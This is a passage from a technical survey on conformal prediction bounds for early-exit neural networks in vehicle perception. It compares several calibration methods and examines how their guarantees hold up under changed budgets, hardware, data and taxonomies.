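where ε is the permitted loss of accuracy. The added 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next object. With 100 examples and a limit of 5%, the early answers may contain at most four more errors than the full network's. An object that only the early exit gets right cancels one that only the full network gets right.

This rule keeps the gap below ε on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version replaces the measured gap with an upper confidence bound. It starts at λ = 1, where the network almost never stops early, and lowers λ as long as the bound stays below ε. In the experiments, this version was set to keep the gap below ε for at least 90% of calibration sets.

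Jazbec and colleagues tested four networks on ImageNet with only 100 calibration images and a limit of 5%. On average, the networks skipped about 61% of their layers under the first rule and 46% under the stricter one. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes where a network assigns a class to every pixel, the stricter rule saved about 35% at a limit of 5% and at most 10% at a limit of 1%. When they bounded the error in the class probabilities instead of the labels, a limit of 1% allowed no early exit at all. This matters for coarse labels because climbing the taxonomy depends on those probabilities.

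One limitation of the guarantee for a vehicle is that it bounds error only relative to the full network. If the last layer has a 9% error rate, a 5% limit allows a total error rate of up to 14%.

The procedure also assumes that raising λ never increases the average error. Jazbec and colleagues infer this from the lower average errors of later exits, but the inference doesn't quite hold, because a higher threshold moves only some objects to a later exit. Suppose the first exit labels 50 objects correctly with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, and the last layer gets 10 of them wrong. Raising λ from 0.8 to 0.9 then adds 10 errors, even if the last layer is far better on everything else. Another procedure, Learn-then-Test, tests candidate thresholds one by one and doesn't need the assumption. Jazbec and colleagues found that it saved less computation, and they recommend it only where later exits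 are known to be worse on average.

The third limitation is that the method bounds the error caused by stopping early to save computation, but not the error caused by running out of time. In a vehicle, a deadline may force the network to stop before any exit has reached λ, which leaves the software with only an answer that the stopping rule would have rejected.

For a budget known in advance, an engineer could instead calibrate the climbing rule separately on each exit's scores and store one threshold per exit. This works if the budget doesn't depend on the scene. If short budgets occur mainly in crowded scenes, a threshold computed from all frames is applied mostly to crowded ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage on selected cases may be far below the stated rate. Calibrating the early exits only on frames from overloaded moments would address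 this, if there are enough such frames.

### A bound for each exit

Khazem (2026), in *SAFE-KD*, gives every exit its own threshold. Exit *j* accepts an object if 1 minus its highest class probability is at most τⱼ, and the network stops at the first exit that accepts. The method aims to bound the selective error at each exit:

P(exit *j*'s label is wrong | exit *j* accepts the object).

A program uses the calibration data to find the loosest τⱼ that keeps a conformal bound on this error within the target. Before this search, every exit learns to imitate a teacher network, whose weights are a running average of the main network's weights, and the earlier exits also learn to imitate the last one. This training makes the exits more accurate.

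On CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes, Khazem compared the result with two common stopping rules at a target of 5%:

| Stopping rule | Selective error | Average depth | Accuracy over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest probability at least 0.9 | 6.8% | 72% | 81.5% |
| low entropy (probability concentrated on few classes) | 7.5% | 65% | 80.9% |
| SAFE-KD | 4.8% | 59% | 82.3% |

SAFE-KD met the target with the fewest layers. Much of the reduction came from training. When the network wasn't trained to imitate a teacher, it needed 88% of its depth to meet the same target.

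The 5% target limits errors only among images that leave before the last layer. Across all images, SAFE-KD got 17.7% of the labels wrong, as the last column shows. If 60% of the images had left early, for example, the rest would have had an error rate of about 37%. On a road, the objects that need every layer probably include distant and partly hidden people, so a bound on the easy objects alone isn't enough.

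The theory behind the threshold is also less firm than the measurements. The theorem in SAFE-KD covers a single exit, fixed beforehand, and allows a small excess that shrinks as the calibration set grows. Khazem notes that it controls a "confidence shortfall event", in which the true class gets too little probability, which usually but not always coincides with a wrong label. The conformal method it relies on is also meant for losses that move in only one direction as the threshold changes, but selective error can move in either. For example, if an exit accepts ten objects with one error and then ten more without any, its selective error falls from 10% to 5%.

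A bound on disagreement needs no labels, but bounds on lost accuracy or selective error need labelled calibration data. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) instead trains a small extra layer to estimate how likely each exit's answer is to be right, and sets thresholds from those estimates. This allows thresholds to be adjusted on unlabelled data, but any error in the estimates carries over to the thresholds.

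### Why a bound at every exit does not bound the final answer

Suppose a network with two early exits keeps the selective error at each of them to 5%. Exit 1 accepts 700 objects and mislabels 35. If exit 2 processed every object, it would accept the same 700 and 100 others, and mislabel 40 of the 800. But exit 2 never receives the 700 that exit 1 accepted. If 30 of its 40 errors are among the other 100, then 30% of the answers it gives are wrong. Together the two exits answer 800 objects and make 65 errors, or 8.1%.

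Khazem leaves an overall guarantee to future work. *Fast yet Safe* avoids the problem by using a shared threshold, because the calibration measures the whole stopping rule at once.

*Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (Habib and Shihab, 2026) shows how bad the problem can get when exits return prediction sets. To adapt its construction to road users, suppose all 1,000 objects are adults and each of three exits may miss the true label 10% of the time. Exit 1 returns {cyclist} for objects 1 to 100 and {adult, cyclist} for the rest. Exit 2 does the same with objects 101 to 200, and exit 3 with objects 201 to 300. Each exit's set contains the true label for 900 objects, so each exit meets its 10% limit.

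If the network stops at the first exit that returns a single class, the error rate is 30%, because every single-class answer in this example is wrong and the rule selects all 300 mistakes. In general, *L* exits with an error rate of α each can produce an error rate of *L*α. Extending this example to ten exits would make every answer wrong. The rule selects small sets without using the true class, as does any system that waits for an answer specific enough to use.

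Real exits tend to make mistakes on the same objects, so the loss of coverage is usually smaller. In Habib and Shihab's experiments on text, sets with 90% coverage guaranteed at every exit averaged only 81.4% once the network selected the exit. Coverage was below 85% in all eight combinations of task and network.

The same problem arises outside early-exit networks. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, point out that picking the smallest of several valid sets can invalidate their coverage. According to *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023), a guarantee also fails if someone chooses the error rate after seeing the data. For example, an engineer might try error rates of 1%, 2% and 5% and keep the one that gives the most useful labels.

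### Dividing the permitted error among the exits

The standard correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, allows each of the *L* exits an error rate of only α/*L*. The chance that at least one exit gives a wrong answer is then at most *L* × α/*L* = α, so the error bound holds whichever exit the network uses.

This repair uses up calibration data quickly. The threshold for each exit is the calibration score with rank

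*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α/*L*)⌉.

With 100 calibration examples, a permitted error rate of 10% and 12 exits, the rank *k* is 101 × 0.9917 = 100.2, rounded up to 101. There are only 100 scores, so the threshold has to be infinite and every prediction set contains every class. With eight exits, *k* is 100 and the method still works, but the threshold is the worst score in the calibration set. At this error rate, a finite threshold requires at least 119 examples for 12 exits and 239 for 24.

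Errors can also add up across exits, to as much as *L*α by the last one, if each exit is calibrated at the full α and returns only the classes that have appeared in every set so far. This method keeps the sets from growing between exits, but once an exit omits a class, no later exit can restore it.

### One bound for the whole path

Habib and Shihab's own method also eliminates classes for good, but it takes this into account in the calibration. It has four steps:

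1. Each exit *j* gives every class *y* a score *r*ⱼ(*y*) = −log *p*ⱼ(*y*), where *p*ⱼ(*y*) is the probability at that exit. An unlikely class has a high score.
2. The program keeps the running maximum for each class, *A*ⱼ(*y*) = max(*r*₁(*y*), …, *r*ⱼ(*y*)), the worst score up to exit *j*.
3. For each calibration example, it takes the true class's running maximum at the last exit. It ranks these values and picks a single threshold *q* at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, as for a single classifier.
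4. In use, exit *j* returns the set *C*ⱼ of all classes with *A*ⱼ(*y*) ≤ *q*.

A running maximum never falls, so a class that leaves the set cannot return, and each set contains all the later ones. The last set contains the true class at a rate of at least 1 − α by the usual ranking argument. Every earlier set contains the true class whenever the last one does, so the same bound holds at every exit without a correction for the number of exits.

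With this score, the method amounts to a simple rule: keep a class only while its probability has stayed above a cut-off at every exit so far. With 999 calibration objects and a permitted error rate of 5%, the program records the lowest probability that any exit gave each object's true class. The 50th-lowest of these values becomes the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.10, and the child at the kerb gets these probabilities:

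| Leaf | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| child | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| cyclist | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| scooter rider | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| the four motor vehicles (each below 0.10) | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| **Set returned** | adult, child, cyclist, scooter rider | adult, child | child |

The network can stop at any of these exits for any reason, such as a time limit, a scheduler's response to processor load, or a set already small enough for the planner. Even if most interruptions happen in crowded scenes, the 95% guarantee still holds on average over all frames, though not necessarily within the crowded ones. Engineers can change the stopping rule without recalibrating, as long as the network, its exits and the scores stay the same. This flexibility suits a vehicle better than a threshold tied to one stopping rule. If every class is ruled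 out, the program returns all of them.

den Hengst and colleagues also calibrate on the worst score, but across cuts of a taxonomy instead of exits.

The drawback is that a poor exit affects all the others. If exit 1 had given the child a probability of 0.09, "child" would have been permanently excluded, despite the 0.85 at exit 3. When this happens to many calibration objects, the cut-off falls and every set grows. In the text experiments, the last set contained on average only 0.01 to 0.08 more classes than one calibrated on the last exit alone. An engineer can also leave out weak exits, but has to choose them using separate data, because choosing them on the calibration set would break the guarantee.

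#### Results on text and images

The text experiments covered four language tasks and two networks. At a target coverage of 90%, the averages were:

| Method | Coverage | Classes per set | Time compared with the full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| each exit calibrated separately | 81.4% | 1.22 | 51% |
| Bonferroni | 95.4% | 1.71 | 79% |
| MinSE | 90.3% | 1.40 | 70% |
| running maximum | 90.1% | 1.41 | 71% |

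MinSE is a version of the method by Hegazy and colleagues, which limits how strongly the choice of a set may depend on the data. It did as well as the running maximum here. Most of the tasks had only two possible answers, so returning a set of two amounted to abstaining.

The image test is closer to a perception system. Habib and Shihab attached 24 exits to a large image network and used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They calibrated with 500 images and had the network stop once at most four classes remained. Coverage was 90.2%, the average set contained 2.76 classes, and the network took 57% of its full running time. The Bonferroni method took 78% of the full time and returned 4.05 classes on average. Without recalibration, raising the limit to 16 classes cut the time to 52%, and lowering it to one increased the time to 68%. Coverage stayed between 90.0% and 90.4%.

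With only 100 calibration images, the number of exits made a large difference to the average size of the sets:

| Exits | Running maximum | MinSE | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.02 | 3.10 | 3.36 |
| 8 | 3.05 | 3.29 | 3.91 |
| 12 | 3.07 | 3.45 | 100 |
| 24 | 3.11 | 3.91 | 100 |

Bonferroni failed at 12 exits, as the calculation above predicts. With 2,000 images and 24 exits, its set size improved to 3.34 classes, compared with 2.63 for the running maximum. The newer method would therefore reduce set size only slightly for a manufacturer with plenty of calibration data and three or four exits, and the main reason to use it would be the freedom to stop at any time.

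The paper is a preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check the measurements. The proof is short and easy to verify. The experiments used no driving data, and the text timings were measured on a data-centre graphics processor, so the savings on a vehicle's computer could be quite different.

#### A separate bound for children

All these rates are averages over objects, so the error rate for one group can be much higher. In one text task with objects grouped by answer, coverage for the harder answer was only 81.1%. Setting a separate threshold for each answer raised it to 89.5%.

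A vehicle that uses prediction sets could apply a separate threshold to children, which the climbing rule doesn't allow. The program already tests every candidate class to build the set, so it can test "child" against a threshold computed only from children. At a permitted error rate of 5%, the set would then include "child" for at least 95% of children on average, however rare they are among all objects.

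### From a set to a coarse label

Many planners expect a single class, so the software has to turn the set into a label. The simplest way is to return the lowest class in the taxonomy that contains every member of the set. Let *v* be that class for the set *C*ⱼ, and *Y* the true leaf. Coverage survives the change:

1. If *Y* is in *C*ⱼ, it lies under *v*, because *v* contains everything in *C*ⱼ.
2. So P(*Y* lies under *v*) ≥ P(*Y* is in *C*ⱼ) ≥ 1 − α.

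The label is therefore a hierarchical error at most a fraction α of the time, wherever the network stops. Den Hengst and colleagues tested the same conversion for a single network. Its use with exits is derived from Habib and Shihab's theorem, and no published work seems to have tested the combination.

For the child in the example, the three exits would return "vulnerable road user", "pedestrian" and "child". The labels can only become more specific as the network runs, because each set contains the next. A planner could start slowing the car for a "vulnerable road user" and refine its response later, without the label switching to another branch in the same frame.

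Calibrating a separate climb at each exit doesn't guarantee that the answers will lie on the same branch of the taxonomy. Each climb, like the algorithm by Mortier and colleagues, starts from the most likely leaf, which may be "cyclist" at one exit and "adult" at the next.

The label's usefulness depends on where the remaining classes sit in the tree. The set {adult, cyclist} becomes "vulnerable road user", but {adult, truck} becomes "object", the root. Both sets have two members, so a small average set size doesn't guarantee a specific label. A planner that accepts sets should receive {adult, truck} rather than "object".

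The conversion also makes the bound stricter than it needs to be. If the object is a cyclist and the set is {adult, scooter rider}, the set omits the true class, but the label "vulnerable road user" is correct. An engineer could avoid this by calibrating on the label instead of the set. For each calibration object, the program would find the smallest *q* at which the last exit's set is not empty and its label includes the true class, then rank those values. A larger *q* can only enlarge the set and broaden the label, so the ranking argument still holds. The permitted error rate would stay the same, and the labels would be more specific.

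### How many examples a strict bound needs

Even a 1% error bound allows many wrong labels in video. A camera that labels one object ten times a second produces 36,000 labels an hour, of which 360 can be wrong. The bound doesn't restrict how those errors are distributed. They could be isolated errors that a tracker smooths over, or 12 people could each be mislabelled for three seconds.

An error rate of one in a million would mean one wrong frame in about 28 hours. As with a single classifier, a finite threshold requires α ≥ 1/(*n* + 1), so α = 10⁻⁶ requires *n* to be at least 999,999. The running maximum has the same minimum for any number of exits, whereas Bonferroni with 12 exits would need about 12 million examples. A separate bound for children would need almost a million examples of children, or about 20 million labelled objects if 5% of objects are children.

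The examples also have to be exchangeable with the objects the vehicle will meet. A camera records a million frames in 28 hours, but 30 consecutive frames of the same child are nearly identical. If each object stays in view for three seconds and the camera sees one at a time, recording a million different objects takes more than 800 hours of driving. Even then, those drives have to resemble the ones the vehicle makes later.

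Coverage also varies more between random draws when the calibration set is small. In one of Habib and Shihab's text tasks, the coverage target was 90%. Over repeated draws of 100 calibration examples, coverage had a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points and fell as low as 84.1%. With 1,500 examples, the standard deviation was 0.6 points and the lowest coverage was 88.8%.

At the strictest bound a calibration set allows, the threshold is the worst score in the set, so a single annotation mistake can determine it. If an annotator labels one truck as a child, the network will probably give "child" a probability close to zero for that object. The threshold drops to that value, and almost every prediction set then contains almost every class. A bound of one in a million therefore requires a million labels with practically no mistakes, even though annotators also have to distinguish distant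 children from distant adults.

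## Whether a bound set in one setting holds in another

An error bound applies to the conditions under which an engineer calibrated it. It depends on the network's scores and stopping rule, and on the kinds of object in the calibration set. Those conditions can change if a manufacturer later installs a cheaper processor, sells the car in a snowier country or revises the taxonomy, and traffic changes from hour to hour.

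The effect of each change depends on how the engineer set the bound. The table compares two approaches. Habib and Shihab use running-maximum sets, which permanently drop a class once its probability falls below a cut-off at any exit. Jazbec and colleagues use a confidence threshold fitted to one stopping rule.

| Change | Running-maximum sets | Threshold fitted to one stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
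| different budget or stopping rule | bound holds on average over all frames | needs refitting |
| faster or slower computer, same arithmetic | bound holds | bound holds unless deadlines cut runs short |
| new precision, retrained network or extra exit | needs fresh calibration | needs fresh calibration |
| new weather, city or sensor | needs new data or an extra assumption | needs new data or an extra assumption |
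| new mix of classes | bound holds if each class has its own cut-off | needs refitting |
| same leaves, grouped differently | bound holds | bound holds for leaf labels, but climbing needs a new threshold |
| successive video frames | needs calibration by object | needs calibration by object |

### A new budget or stopping rule

Habib and Shihab's guarantee holds for any stopping rule that doesn't use the true label and that returns a set containing every class that would remain at the last exit. The rule may choose the exit at random, and the software may return the smallest coarse class that contains the set.

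Trimming the set isn't safe. Suppose an early exit returns {adult, child} and the software passes on only "adult" because it is more likely. If the last exit would have returned {child}, the trimmed set doesn't contain the final one, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Habib and Shihab tried a more cautious rule on their 24-exit image network. The network stopped only if every remaining class also cleared the cut-off by a margin. With the same cut-off, the average set shrank from 2.76 classes to 2.52, and the running time rose from 57% to 61% of a full run. Coverage barely changed, from 90.2% to 90.1%.

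A threshold fitted to one stopping rule is less flexible. In the same comparison, Habib and Shihab had to refit the method by Jazbec and colleagues for every budget. Suppose 60% of objects leave at the first exit because the confidence in their labels is high enough, and 4% of those labels are wrong. The other 40% run to the last layer, where 10% are wrong, so the overall error rate is 6.4%. If a busy processor stops half of the uncertain objects at the first exit, where 30% of their labels are wrong, the overall error rate rises to 10.4%. Jazbec and colleagues treat such externally forced exits as a separate problem.

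Better probabilities at each exit don't make a threshold hold in other settings either. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, applied temperature scaling to each exit of a network trained on CIFAR-100. This cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 21 percentage points to 2, but accuracy at a quarter of the full network's computation rose only from 71.4% to 71.9%. A small added network that predicted whether it was worth continuing raised accuracy to 73.3%, although its scores, read as estimates of accuracy, were off by 15 points. A network that the researchers deliberately made overconfident also used its computation better than the calibrated version. A calibrated exit passes every doubtful object to later layers, even when none of those layers will classify it correctly.

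#### A bound that depends on the exits in use

Other theory compares a network's error on its training data with its error on new data from the same source. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Do Early-Exit Networks Generalize?*, derive such a bound for networks with exits. For a fixed stopping rule, with probability at least 1 − δ,

new error ≤ training error + √((*H* + ln(2√*n*/δ)) / (2*n*)),

where *n* is the number of training examples. *H* is the entropy of the exits, −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ, and *p*ₖ is the share of inputs that leave at exit *k*. It is zero if all inputs leave at the same exit and highest if they spread evenly over all exits. A new stopping rule changes those shares, and with them the bound.

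Guo and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a six-exit network:

| Stopping rule | Average exit used | Measured gap between training and new data | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| aggressive | 2.1 | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| moderate | 3.4 | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| conservative | 4.8 | 3.1% | 5.2% |
| always the last exit | 6.0 | 3.8% | 6.8% |

A network that always uses the last exit has an entropy of zero, so the formula above would give it the smallest bound. But its reported bound is the largest, so the figures must also reflect the network's depth. A small gap doesn't imply a small error, since a network can do equally badly on old and new data. In other tests the bound was up to 3.9 times the measured gap, and Guo and colleagues conclude that it can't replace validation data where the stakes are high.

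### Short budgets in crowded scenes

Crowded scenes take up computing time, so vehicles tend to have the shortest budgets when objects are hardest to classify. Let *p* be the share of frames with a short budget, and let *e*ₛ and *e*ₗ be the error rates on frames with short and long budgets. A bound of α on the overall error rate means

*p* *e*ₛ + (1 − *p*) *e*ₗ ≤ α.

If the long-budget frames contain no errors, *e*ₛ can be as high as α/*p*. Suppose a vehicle processes 10,000 frames, 1,000 of them with short budgets, under a 5% bound. The bound permits 500 wrong frames, and all of them may have short budgets, so half of the short-budget answers could be wrong while the average bound holds.

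A 5% bound on errors across all frames protects short-budget frames less as overloads become rarer. If a faster processor reduces the share of short-budget frames from 10% to 5%, the same bound would permit errors on all of them.

This applies to running-maximum sets too, because their guarantee is an average over all frames. However, stopping early never removes the true class from a set that would have contained it at the last exit. Errors would concentrate in short-budget frames because crowded images are harder, for instance when people partly hide one another. Skipping the later layers would add no errors.

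With separate thresholds for each exit, even the average error rate can exceed the bound. Suppose the first exit mislabels 2% of objects in quiet scenes and 12% in crowded ones. If 70% of the calibration objects come from quiet scenes, the average is 5% and the exit meets its target. But if the vehicle uses this exit only when it is overloaded, which happens only in crowded scenes, the exit's error rate in use is 12%.

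Calibrated probabilities hide the same difference. Kubaty and colleagues point out that calibration is an average over all inputs that receive the same confidence. An exit might give 90% confidence to a group of objects, two thirds of them in quiet scenes and one third in crowded ones. If it is right 98% of the time in the quiet scenes and 74% in the crowded ones, its average accuracy is 90%, so it is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level.

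### Calibration by group

The usual fix is to compute a separate threshold for each group of inputs, such as crowded frames with short budgets, using only that group's calibration examples. Each group then has its own 5% bound, so the overall error rate stays within 5% however often overloads occur. The method assumes that, within each group, later examples are exchangeable with the calibration examples.

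The software must determine the group before it sets the threshold. An engineer can therefore define groups by the time available, the processor load or the number of detected objects, but not by the exit at which the set became small enough, because the set depends on the threshold. If a short budget always ends at the first exit, the engineer can calibrate that group on the first exit's scores alone.

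The examples also have to come from moments when the system is overloaded. Running ordinary frames through the first exit would reproduce the short time budget but not the crowded scenes that accompany it. The test fleet must therefore record the available time with every frame, and annotators must label enough of the rare frames in which time ran short.

Every group needs at least 19 examples for a 5% bound, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%, so rare combinations require many labelled objects. If 10% of objects appear in overloaded frames and 5% of those are children, one object in 200 is a child in an overloaded frame. Finding 99 such children takes about 20,000 labelled objects, and finding 999 takes about 200,000. Even with the minimum 99 examples for a 1% target, about one calibration set in 20 would leave the true error rate above 3%.

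Habib and Shihab tested the repair in a simulation with three groups, in which only the groups' proportions changed after calibration. The target coverage was 90%. Separate thresholds raised coverage in the hardest group from 68.9% to 91.5% and overall coverage from 81.1% to 91.3%.

A test on real text was less successful. Separate calibration on only 72 examples raised the difficult group's coverage from 66.9% to 80.5%, still short of 90%. With 82 test examples, the 95% confidence interval was 70.6% to 87.6%. The small calibration set could explain part of the shortfall, since a valid threshold from 72 examples has a one-in-20 chance of a true coverage below about 84%. A manufacturer that wants to protect a rare group can't rely on so few examples.

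### A new computer, precision or exit schedule

A slower processor that performs the same arithmetic produces the same scores later, so the vehicle may reach fewer exits before its deadline. This amounts to a change of budget, and running-maximum sets remain valid under it.

Engineers often convert a network from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones to make it run faster, but the lower precision changes its scores. The true class's probability may fall from 0.101 to 0.097, in which case a cut-off of 0.10 removes it. If engineers can show that no probability changes by more than 0.01, they can lower the cut-off to 0.09, and every class in the old set stays in the new one. Tests on a sample can't prove such a limit for every image, so they could also calibrate for 95.5% coverage instead of 95% to allow for larger changes in, say, 0.5% of objects.

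Recalibrating is usually better because it needs no new labels. Engineers can run the existing calibration images through the converted network on the new device and compute a new cut-off.

A retrained network also needs to be recalibrated, even if its accuracy hasn't changed. Habib and Shihab cite work on language models in which coverage can collapse before accuracy does as training continues. They kept their own networks fixed after calibration, so their experiments don't measure how much an update would reduce coverage.

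They also list the exit schedule among the changes that need fresh calibration. An added exit is another point at which the true class can fall below the cut-off. Their proof implies that removing an exit is an exception. If the old cut-off is kept, each class has one fewer chance to drop out, so the final set stays the same or grows and the bound still holds. The sets may be larger than necessary until the engineer recalibrates.

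### New weather, cities and sensors

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests a change of city and a change of manoeuvre on nuScenes, a set of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. A model predicted each vehicle's position six seconds ahead, assuming constant speed and heading. Circles around the predicted positions, calibrated on 1,000 of the 49,787 recorded paths, were meant to contain the true position 90% of the time.

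*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same collection with a learned model and a change of speed. The first paper also calibrated an image classifier on clear ImageNet photographs and tested it on photographs with added noise. All the tests aimed for 90% coverage:

| Calibrated on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| vehicles in Boston | vehicles in Singapore | almost no change in the model's errors |
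| vehicles driving straight | turning vehicles | 66.9% coverage |
| traffic below 5 m/s | traffic at 5 m/s or more | 99.8% coverage |
| clear photographs | photographs with slight noise | 87% coverage |
| clear photographs | photographs with heavy noise | 50% coverage |

The change of city barely affected the error because the model uses only a vehicle's motion. The 90th-percentile error was 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 metres in the other. Turning had a larger effect, raising that error from 20.2 to 29.7 metres, because the model assumes straight driving. A camera classifier might do worse in a new city, where clothing, vehicles and light differ, so the result across cities doesn't transfer to labels.

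The paper on speed concludes that coverage never fell below the target, but it tested only bounds calibrated on slow traffic and applied to fast traffic. Those bounds were too cautious because fast traffic was easier to predict. A bound calibrated on fast traffic would probably miss its coverage target on a slow, crowded street.

Other reassuring results come from recalibrating in the new setting. The speed paper's model predicted pedestrians' paths in scenes not seen in training, with an average coverage of 90.9%, but its thresholds came from half of each new scene's test data. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) used a detector trained on ordinary driving images from the BDD dataset and apparently calibrated its boxes separately on each test dataset, including CODA, a collection of unusual road objects. Coverage remained valid on CODA, but enlarging the boxes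 fixed noticeably fewer poor detections than on familiar data.

These results show that a network trained elsewhere can have a valid bound once an engineer has calibrated it on local data. If the camera changes, the engineer needs new images and a new threshold, but the old images can be reused if only the processor changes.

None of these driving tests used labels from a taxonomy. A coarse label may still be correct when a set of leaf classes misses the true class, so 50% coverage for leaf sets doesn't imply a 50% error rate for hierarchical labels. The figures also don't show how much coarser the labels would have to become in fog or snow to keep the same error rate.

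### Corrections for changed data

If new labelled data aren't available, an engineer can correct the old threshold at the price of an extra assumption.

#### Weighting by likelihood ratio

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new setting. An example with input *x* gets the weight

*w*(*x*) = probability of *x* in the new setting / probability of *x* in the old setting.

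The program then chooses the smallest threshold for which the examples scoring at or below it make up at least 1 − α of the total weight, where the total includes the new object's weight.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration frames show daylight and 100 show night, but the fleet now drives half its hours at night. Each daylight frame gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each night frame 0.5/0.1, or 5. If a threshold gives 98% coverage by day and 88% by night, average coverage is 97% without the weights and 93% with them. The target is 95%, so the program has to loosen the threshold.

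Weighting also makes the data less informative. By a standard formula, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², the 1,000 frames in this example carry about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. Weighting also cannot correct for snow if the calibration set contains no snowy frames.

The method assumes that the probability of each label stays the same for a given image. A fleet that starts driving near schools may break this assumption unless location is one of the inputs, because the same blurred figure is more likely to be a child near a school than on an industrial estate. The weights must also be accurate, and they are difficult to estimate for camera images.

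*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives approximate coverage for every shift whose likelihood ratio belongs to a family of functions that the engineer chooses beforehand, and it doesn't require one exact set of weights. These shifts can change the labels as well as the images, but coverage isn't guaranteed for shifts outside the family.

#### Distance between distributions

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, limit how much coverage a change can cost:

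coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ *w*ᵢ *d*ᵢ.

Here *w*ᵢ is the share of weight the engineer assigns in advance to calibration example *i*. The distance *d*ᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the data changes if example *i* and the new object trade places. It is zero for exchangeable data and at most 1.

If half the calibration frames are recent, with a distance of 0.02, and half are from last summer, with a distance of 0.20, equal weights could lower coverage by up to 11 percentage points. Giving the recent frames 90% of the weight reduces the possible loss to 3.8 points, although it also makes the threshold depend on fewer examples. The formula holds for any type of change, but to guarantee a particular coverage with it, an engineer needs an upper limit on the distances, which are usually unknown.

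The unified-perspective paper builds such a limit into the threshold. It allows every score to rise by up to η and a share ρ of objects to change in any way at all. The program calibrates for coverage of 1 − α + ρ and then adds η to the threshold. For turning vehicles, the results were:

| Allowance | Coverage | Radius of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| none | 66.9% | 20.3 m |
| errors up to 8 m larger | 91.8% | 31.1 m |
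| errors up to 5 m larger, any change for 5% of vehicles | 90.5% | 30.2 m |
| the same, with extra caution for unlucky calibration sets | 96.9% | 36.7 m |

The correction restores coverage, but a circle 30 metres in radius is much wider than most streets, so it is of little use to a planner. Much of that radius is due to the crude motion model, which needed 24 metres even without a change.

With photographs, a fixed allowance worked only for mild changes. Slight motion blur reduced coverage to 87.4%, with sets typically containing 1.8 classes. The cautious correction raised coverage to 96.0%, but the sets then typically contained 6.8 classes. Coverage fell again as the corruption became more severe. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* sets this allowance so that a simpler correction just reaches 90% at the mildest corruption.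 An engineer without labelled images of the new conditions would have to guess the allowance.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled data from the new setting to correct for the change, and its tests include images with fog. A fleet can easily collect unlabelled images, which can show that the scores have changed but can't by themselves show how often the true class is missing.

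#### Online adjustment

Instead of estimating the change in advance, a program can adjust the threshold after every result:

*q*ₜ₊₁ = *q*ₜ + γ(*m*ₜ − α),

where *m*ₜ is 1 if the set at time *t* missed the true class and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss raises the threshold and makes later sets larger. Summing the formula over *T* predictions shows that the average rate of misses differs from α by (*q*ₜ₊₁ − *q*₁)/(γ*T*), taken at *t* = *T*. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most about 1/(γ*T*).

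With a step of 0.005 and ten predictions a second, the limit is about 33 percentage points after one minute, which is no protection, and about 0.6 points after an hour. The method also reacts only after errors occur. With a permitted error rate of 5%, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 takes at least 11 misses.

This guarantee doesn't need exchangeable data, but the program has to receive the true label after each prediction, and a vehicle on the road has no annotator to supply it. The vehicle could use the label it gives the same person later from close up, but that label may also be wrong, and the vehicle may never get a close view of a person who walks away. Online adjustment therefore suits a fleet whose manufacturer labels samples every day better than it suits a single car entering a snowstorm.

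### A new mix of classes

Children make up a larger share of road users near a school, even if each child looks the same to the classifier as elsewhere. Suppose the sets contain the true class for 80% of children and 95.8% of other road users. Overall coverage is 95% if 5% of road users are children, but falls to 91.1% if 30% are.

If prediction sets use a separate cut-off for each class, coverage meets the target within every class, so overall coverage still meets it however the class proportions change. This fix can't be applied to the climbing rule.

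Changes in the mix of environments can cause similar losses. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) divided its test data into 26 domains with three classes each and varied their proportions at random. Standard calibration missed its target in some of the mixes. Calibrating for the worst case met the target in every mix but gave far more coverage than necessary. The paper's methods that adapt to the mix also met the target. For road users, a worst-case threshold set for night would often replace "pedestrian" with "vulnerable road user" even on an easy, sunny day.

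### A revised taxonomy

Regrouping the leaves doesn't affect the coverage of prediction sets, and the smallest class that contains a set is still correct whenever the set includes the true leaf. Regrouping changes only how specific that label is.

The climbing rule does need a new threshold. In the earlier example, a classifier gave "adult" 0.38, "child" 0.24, "cyclist" 0.20 and "scooter rider" 0.08. With a threshold of 0.65, the rule climbs past "pedestrian" (0.62) to "vulnerable road user" (0.90), which is right if the object is a cyclist. If an engineer groups adults, children and scooter riders together because they may all change direction suddenly, the new class has a probability of 0.70. The rule then stops at that class, which is the wrong label for a cyclist.

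Merging two leaves is also safe for running-maximum sets. A merged class "car or van" is at least as probable as "car" at every exit, so it stays in the set whenever "car" would have. Splitting a leaf takes much more work. To separate wheelchair users from other adults, the manufacturer has to retrain the network, and annotators have to recheck every calibration image labelled "adult".

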